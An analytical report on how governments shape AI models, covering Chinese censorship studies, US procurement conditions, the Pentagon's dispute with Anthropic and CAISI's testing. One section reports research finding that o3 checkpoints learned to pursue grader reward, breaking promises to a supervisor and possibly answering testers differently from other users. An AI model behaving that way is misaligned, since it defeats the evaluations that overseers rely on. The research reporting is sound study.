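*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, with paired prompts. All the political requests concerned lawful, peaceful activity, and the prompts in each set differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the share of English requests that the models refused.

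| Models | Request about China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

In one pair, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution can't explain this difference, because the requests were otherwise identical. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, perhaps because organising a petition there can be dangerous for the user. That could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but their refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher for China than for a foreign democracy, compared with 23 points for the American models.

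The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, so they weren't only avoiding criticism. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised a government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, the three that never declined the task correctly classified 95% of the purely critical ones as posing no risk of bringing crowds together. The excess refusals therefore don't come from an inability to tell criticism from organising.

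Other comparisons show less difference between the two countries' models. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. With only eight models, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, and ten treated these claims much like any other political topic. However, it attributes the low scores of two Chinese developers partly to censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both DeepSeek-R1 and an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1, declined political content with negligible malicious intent.

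Chinese official positions also appear in answers about other countries. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, such material displaced much of the answer in 24% of English cases and 59% of Mandarin ones. The effect varied with topics such as human rights and political opposition, but not with whether a country was friendly or hostile to China. The government has little obvious reason to want a useless answer about Australia, so this may be an unintended effect of training models to react to certain subjects. CEIAS asked each question only once per model in each language and used Claude, an American model, to score the answers.

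The language of the question does not always have the same effect. On the most sensitive topics in CEIAS's test, GLM-5 inserted official material in 8% of English answers and 62% of Mandarin ones, while Qwen 3.5 did so in about 14% of answers in both languages. In the paired prompts of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the gap between China and other countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. Part of the reason is that the models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

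### Filters or weights

Tests of a chat service measure the model and its filters together. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues separated the two by decrypting the traffic between their browser and five Chinese services in March 2025. They sent 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. Services blocked some questions before the model began to answer, others at the web search stage, and others while the answer was appearing. When the researchers asked who leads China, for example, Qwen's server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping, but the browser showed only a content warning.

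Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures leave out refusals and official positions that came from the model itself, so Doubao may censor more than its low figure suggests. Blocks on questions were almost perfectly consistent, but blocks on answers varied between attempts, partly because a model words its answer differently each time. Across the services, answers to 349 questions were blocked at least once, but only 29 of those questions had their answers blocked on all five attempts.

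Whether the censorship affects foreign users depends on whether it comes from a filter or from post-training. A filter runs on the company's servers and affects only people who use its service. That can include foreigners, and Ablove and colleagues saw the same blocks on questions from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Post-training also affects anyone who downloads the weights, even if they run them offline, and any company that builds a product on them. The Measures do not cover a foreign company's service for users outside China, but if that service runs the weights, the Measures may still have shaped the answers its users get.

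A hosted model can be censored much more heavily than its weights alone. Naseh and colleagues ran the weights of QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, and it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. The version on Alibaba's website was much stricter, so most of its censorship apparently came from the service. R1's censorship, by contrast, remained when people ran the weights locally.

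Colville and colleagues found that Kimi-K2-Thinking was sometimes more open on Kimi's international website than as a downloadable model. The downloadable model mostly repeated official positions, while the website gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The researchers think this was because the website could search foreign sources. The website started answering some other questions from those sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

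### Models built on Chinese weights

Developers around the world adapt Chinese weights because they are capable and free. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign ones that had built on Chinese models, and found some official messaging in all of them. One of the companies, Abeja of Japan, had a government grant and had built its model on Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model once answered that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

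NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, is based on DeepSeek-V3. Asked about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", it gave balanced information, but when "its" was misspelled as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. This suggests that later training had covered up DeepSeek-V3's original behaviour without removing it.

These cases show that censorship can survive adaptation, but not how often it does. The report is a qualitative study, and the researchers repeated a question three times only if they doubted the first answer. It mentions a chatbot for Ugandan languages built on Qwen, but only to illustrate how widely developers use Qwen's weights, and it gives no test results for the chatbot. CEIAS can't show how often censorship survives either, because it tested the Chinese companies' models through an online service, not other developers' adaptations.

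Adapting a Chinese model can also bring in another government's interests. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the UAE had built on Qwen2.5. In English, it described human rights abuses by the UAE in prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable.

Other evidence suggests that much of the censorship can disappear even when nobody tries to remove it. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. This may be because few of the examples concerned Chinese politics. But the test counted only refusals and stock answers, so it could have missed soft propaganda.

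Deliberately removing the censorship can also work. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored subjects and released the result as R1-1776. It gave no refusals or stock answers to any of the 10,030 prompts, but its accuracy may have suffered. For 600 prompts, Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with uncensored ones they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged the original more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of cases, respectively. For instance, R1-1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The judges may have made mistakes, and a comparison between two answers doesn't show how accurate either one is.

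Colville and colleagues are more pessimistic about removal. None of the retrained models they tested was free of official messaging, and they cite cases where it returned after developers compressed a retrained model to run on smaller computers. They also found that newer weights can be more restrictive than older ones. Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, while Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Qwen3's answers also varied by language. In English it defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

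## Conditions attached to government purchases

A government can also influence a model as a customer. China's Interim Measures restrict which political statements AI models may make. The United States has no such federal law, but federal agencies buy AI and can attach conditions to their purchases. These conditions can cover how a model answers, which uses the company must allow and what it must disclose. A company can decline the sale, so the government's influence depends on what the company would lose by declining.

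### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids them to slant their answers towards an ideological dogma. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

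*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-26-04, explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must include terms on compliance with the principles in every new contract for a language model, and should add them to existing contracts where feasible. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

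Vendors must give the agency their acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and what its risks are, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that needs more can also ask about:

- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy;
- system prompts, especially on how to handle incomplete or disputed information;
- the kinds of output that filters block;
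- the vendor's own tests for bias, such as paired prompts on political topics;
- controls that a reseller has added to another company's model;
- any training or development outside the United States, and in which country;
- any change made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government.

The last item could give agencies direct evidence of influence that researchers usually have to infer from a model's answers. As worded, it covers the laws of American states as well as those of China or the European Union. But the memo does not require anyone to publish the vendors' responses, and it does not cover changes vendors made to satisfy the US government.

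### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then drafted a standard clause for buying AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, March 2026), went well beyond the order. After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft in June. The table draws on the March draft and on three lawyers' comparison of the two drafts, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

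| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "any lawful Government purpose" | Purposes set out in the contract |
| Refusals | The system must not refuse because of the company's discretionary policies | Requirement removed |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign components | Contractors must use American-controlled models as much as possible; incidental foreign components allowed if they bring no risk of foreign control |
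| Unbiased AI Principles | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Contractors must ensure compliance |
| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to disclose the questions or methods | At any time, with disclosure only if the government penalises a contractor for bias |

The March rule on refusals would have overridden many ordinary safety policies, since companies adopt most of these at their own discretion. But the draft also said the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A company could therefore have removed a filter or rewritten a system prompt, but refusals the model had learned in post-training would have remained. The draft did not explain how a company could meet the requirement in that case.

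The ban on foreign AI would have excluded products built on Chinese weights, but also those containing open-source components from allied countries.

Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major problems with the June draft, including the principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts to follow the principles.

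GSA issued a final clause in the autumn, effective October 19, 2026, as a policy that agencies can use while formal rulemaking follows. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights. This exception does not cover models with only published weights.

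The government kept its right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause overrides a company's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

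### Removing bias or adding it

The administration argues that it is removing bias, and says it wants to buy models that are reliable and "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". In its view, developers have already built their own opinions into their models, and the government is only refusing to pay for those opinions. This argument has some merit, because models do have slants, as the comparison of GPT-4o with DeepSeek showed, and any customer may reasonably ask for accurate answers. The order also allows opinions that the user requests or can easily see, so it is aimed mainly at hidden slant.

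Critics reply that the principles are too vague to be neutral. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the principles from the June draft. They objected that the draft used terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without saying how developers should apply or measure them. The government would judge compliance with its own tests, which would give it wide discretion over who passes. They warned that developers might change their models to suit the political aims of whichever administration was in office.

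The March draft makes this worry more credible. Its only example of an ideological dogma was "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", policies that the Trump administration opposes. The draft also left out the order's exception for opinions that users request or can easily see. The June draft dropped the example. The final clause mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", but it still tells contractors to have the model prioritise "scientific inquiry" and "objectivity", two of the terms that EPIC's coalition had called undefined.

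The final clause also leaves the government much of its discretion, because a test can cover any factor the government chooses. Keeping test questions secret has a legitimate purpose, since a company that knows them can train its model to pass without otherwise improving it. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the questions favour one party. M-26-04 still directs agencies to include terms on the two principles in their contracts, regardless of GSA's own clause.

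### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model, not what the model said about politics. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what happened next.

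Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company added that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so they were only partly a technical judgment about safety.

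The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. The dispute was therefore at least partly about who decides. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Having to make such calls could seriously handicap the military in a war.

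In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk to national security and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on its use through the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods essential to national security.

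Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

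### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One of the laws concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press.

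In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, punished it without a fair hearing and gone beyond what the law on sabotage allows. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

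Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his negotiator told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whichever company it likes, but she found the much wider penalties illegal. She blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

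A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that overly restricted models might fail during important operations. It found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing military functions (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

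The evidence in the California case weakens the fear that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, but it doesn't rule out Anthropic training a future version to refuse some military tasks. The Pentagon's own tests might catch such a change, though no test covers every situation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

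For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By November 20 the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

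The two rulings also differ over whose interest the government was pursuing. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, which would be an interest of the people in office. The appeals court accepted a military reason, which would be a national interest. In either case, Anthropic stood to lose far more than the original agreement was worth. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so another company watching the dispute might accept similar terms even if it cared little about the contract itself.

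### Did the public model change?

There is no evidence that the dispute changed how the public version of Claude behaves. Anthropic refused the demand, and the two limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Removing them would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude Gov, but not the model's weights. The government's response affected only agencies' and contractors' access to Claude, not how it answered. The export controls of June 2026, by contrast, led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone.

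No published before-and-after test shows that Executive Order 14319, M-26-04 or the GSA clause changed a model's answers. Such a test would have to put the same political questions to versions of the same model from before and after the order. Even a clear change would be hard to attribute to the government, because companies also have commercial reasons to avoid seeming partisan.

### From a government contract to everyone's model

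Whether a purchase condition can affect other users depends on how the company meets it. One way is to make a separate version for the government. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The March draft of the GSA clause would have made this separation stricter by reserving any model customised under the contract for the government's exclusive use.

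Anthropic's dispute with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, shows how a company can solve a government customer's problem without changing the model for other customers. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Lin's order doesn't describe the technical fix, but nothing in it suggests that Anthropic relaxed the refusals for everyone.

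The CDC case also shows that agencies sometimes use the same model as the public. A company can give agencies a different system prompt or filter without changing the public model. But the June draft listed training data selection and fine-tuning among the ways a company might introduce ideological content, and a company that changed either to comply would have to maintain a second set of weights or change the public model too.

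The final clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's output more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards. A company might therefore consider the government's likely reaction before it updates a shared model for everyone. This is plausible, but there is no evidence of it so far.

Third, a company could change the written principles it uses to train all its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. A few new sentences about neutrality could then affect answers on many subjects, if training on principles carries over to situations it did not cover.

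Anthropic's research gives some reason to think that training a model in one kind of situation can change its behaviour in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

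Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training can carry over widely, not that training usually does. Their experiments are stronger evidence about the methods they tested, but Lindsey's remark is a better guide to what developers should expect in general.

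For government purchases, this suggests that how a company complies may matter more than how the condition is worded. Training a model on questions that resemble the government's tests may have little effect beyond those questions, while rewriting the company's principles and training the model on the reasons for them could affect users outside the government. Keeping the tests secret might push companies towards the second approach, since they cannot train on questions they have not seen. But neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey studied political neutrality or a government's purchase terms, and there is no public evidence that any company has rewritten its principles to win a federal contract.

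## Government testing and the choice of tests

A government can also shape models by testing them, even if it doesn't buy or ban any. Its choice of tests determines which faults become visible, because people can compare models only on things that somebody has measured. It also changes the models, because developers choose between candidate versions by their scores and train models to score well. Both effects can occur even when the government acts in good faith. An agency that worries about hacking will test for hacking and learn little about how the same models describe a border dispute.

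### How choosing the best score can add slant

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained ten versions of a model and will release the one that scores highest on an official test of knowledge about world affairs. Officials wrote the answer key, which uses their government's borders and place names for disputed territories. Versions slanted towards that government therefore tend to score somewhat higher. The developer doesn't measure slant or want to increase it.

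Let T be a version's test score and S its slant, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that T and S are jointly normal (both follow the bell curve) with a correlation ρ of 0.5, and that the ten versions are independent of each other. A version with score t has an expected slant of ρt, or half its score. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the expected slant of the released version is 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations above the average. In about four cases out of five, the released version will be more slanted than average.

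Choosing from more candidates makes the effect larger. The best of 100 scores 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, which raises the expected slant to about 1.25. Choosing by score leaves the expected slant unchanged if the two are unrelated, and reduces it if the test penalises slant. Real candidates often share the same pretraining and differ very little, in which case a slant of 0.77 standard deviations may be too small for users to notice. But the example leaves out training towards the test, which could change a model much more than choosing among finished versions.

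The government's interest shaped this model, by the counterfactual definition, if a government with different territorial claims would have written a different answer key. But an investigator searching the developer's records would find no order to favour the government.

### When a model learns what its grader wants

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work out what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

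A model that follows its developer's wishes behaves the same as one that follows its grader, as long as the developer and grader agree. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents in which the two disagreed. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

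A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 other coding tests, later versions also moved further towards whatever coding style they had learned the grader preferred, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

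Højmark and colleagues define "grader" broadly enough to include officials who test a model. A model with this habit might give a government's testers the answers they seem to want and answer other people differently. A good score would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, especially if the model can recognise the test, as GPT-5.5 did in one example the researchers picked out. They did not study government tests or political questions, and the released o3 had further training that the versions they studied lacked.

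### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. By late 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. A national interest therefore influenced which models and which faults the center was told to examine.

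CAISI published its first large evaluation, of three DeepSeek models, in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models. The evaluation also covered performance, cost and security. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

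In December 2025 CAISI published a more detailed political comparison with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. It asked the models questions and checked their answers against a set of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the talking points it agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic.

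| Evaluation | Chinese models | American models | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | DeepSeek echoed four times as many Party narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 (political test only) | Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Next-80B, R1, R1-0528 | GPT-5 | Kimi: about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with other Chinese models for comparison | Mainly GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | None published |

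CAISI added questions between its first two evaluations, so their scores are not comparable. It also describes the alignment score as a measure of censorship, although agreeing with talking points is only one form of censorship. A model that refused every question would presumably agree with few talking points and could look uncensored. For DeepSeek-R1, counting agreement is probably better than counting refusals, since Naseh and colleagues found that the model usually answered with stock statements and seldom refused.

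CAISI found R1-0528 to be the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Colville and colleagues separately found some of the highest levels of official messaging in the same model, so there is little reason to think CAISI invented the pattern. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. In the press release on DeepSeek, Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

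Technical choices can also affect which country's models look better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested safeguards on American models with their developers' filters switched on, and ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. This comparison fairly reflects what each user gets, because downloaded weights come without a filter. But the filters may explain some of the difference in how often the models answered sensitive biological questions, so that difference doesn't show that American developers trained their models more carefully.

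### Testing for one government's claims

None of these three evaluations reports a score for agreement with American government positions. That omission is unsurprising given CAISI's instructions, and other official tests may exist, including secret ones. The omission doesn't make the Chinese results wrong, and it isn't evidence that American models repeat their government's claims.

The choice of tests limits what readers can conclude from the results. Imagine that one model repeats eight misleading Chinese claims and no American ones, while another repeats two Chinese claims and ten American ones. A test that covers only Chinese claims would make the first model look four times as slanted, although the second repeats more misleading claims overall. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones has this limitation. It supports the conclusion that DeepSeek's models favour the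 Chinese government more than the American models do, but it can't show that the American models are neutral. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-4o was friendlier than DeepSeek-R1 to the United States, which is a reason to test American models for a pro-American slant too.

The fourfold ratio also means that the American models echoed some Party narratives. These may have come from Chinese state media in the training data, though misleading claims can reach a model in other ways.

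A model is not at fault for agreeing with a government that is right, so a test of American claims would need a list of official American claims that are false or misleading. An American agency would find this list hard to write because it would have to call its own government's statements false. A Chinese regulator would face the same problem with Chinese claims. Researchers outside both governments, or an agency in a third country, could write such a list more easily. Testing both countries' claims with the same method, in several languages, would also show whether the way the questions are asked tends to make models agree with any government.

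### A classified benchmark

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the most important American tests out of public view. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. A model that is capable enough counts as a "covered frontier model". As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, developers may volunteer to give the government 30 days to examine a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

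The order gave the agencies until August 1 to define a covered model. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who may read it.

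The review is formally voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps in coverage. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, so developers may not feel free to decline.

The benchmark measures hacking ability, so it gives developers no direct reason to change how a model describes the government. But a developer might weaken a model's hacking skills to keep it below the threshold, which would serve both public safety and the American state. Officials may also ask participating companies about their training data and the results of their own tests, and could use these conversations to request changes informally. There is no public evidence that developers have weakened models for this reason or that officials have made such requests.

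Critics also doubt that the agencies can do the work. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the tests, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration.

### The order to stop publishing

On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while agencies carried out the executive order, and CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

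CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 report that summer. CAISI's website lists July 8 as the date the assessment was completed, but the report quotes the company's market value as of July 17, so the published version must have been finished at least nine days later. The pause therefore did not stop every report. It may have mainly concerned American models, since the AI Action Plan still called for reports on Chinese ones, or officials may have made an exception, but no public statement confirms either explanation.

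The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but includes no political test. CAISI may have dropped the test or kept the results private. In an August 13 letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether.

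A wish to flatter American companies doesn't fully explain what officials publish. The report left out the political test, whose results would probably have embarrassed a Chinese developer, since CEIAS had found much official Chinese material in the Mandarin answers of GLM-5, an earlier model in the series. The report also credited GLM-5.2 with the overall capabilities of an American model only about six months older.

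Officials have sound reasons to keep some results secret. The *Journal* linked the pause to fears that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the test questions, as it does with the bias tests for government purchases.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted many of these concerns but asked the White House in a June 30 letter to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In the letter, printed in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also notes that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments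 with developers and researchers.

The GLM-5.2 report is a good example of a compromise between secrecy and disclosure. Several of its tests, including those on hacking and biology, use private questions, but CAISI published the scores and described the methods. The security argument for secrecy is strong for the questions and for working attacks, weaker for overall scores, and weakest for a political test, because knowing how often a model repeats Party talking points doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

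### American tests before British ones

A second government's tests can reveal faults that the first missed or chose not to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models before release if their developers agree. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico reported the story and traced the request to Cairncross's office, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

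Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Politico took the decision as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. Anthropic declined to comment, so its exact reasons are unknown.

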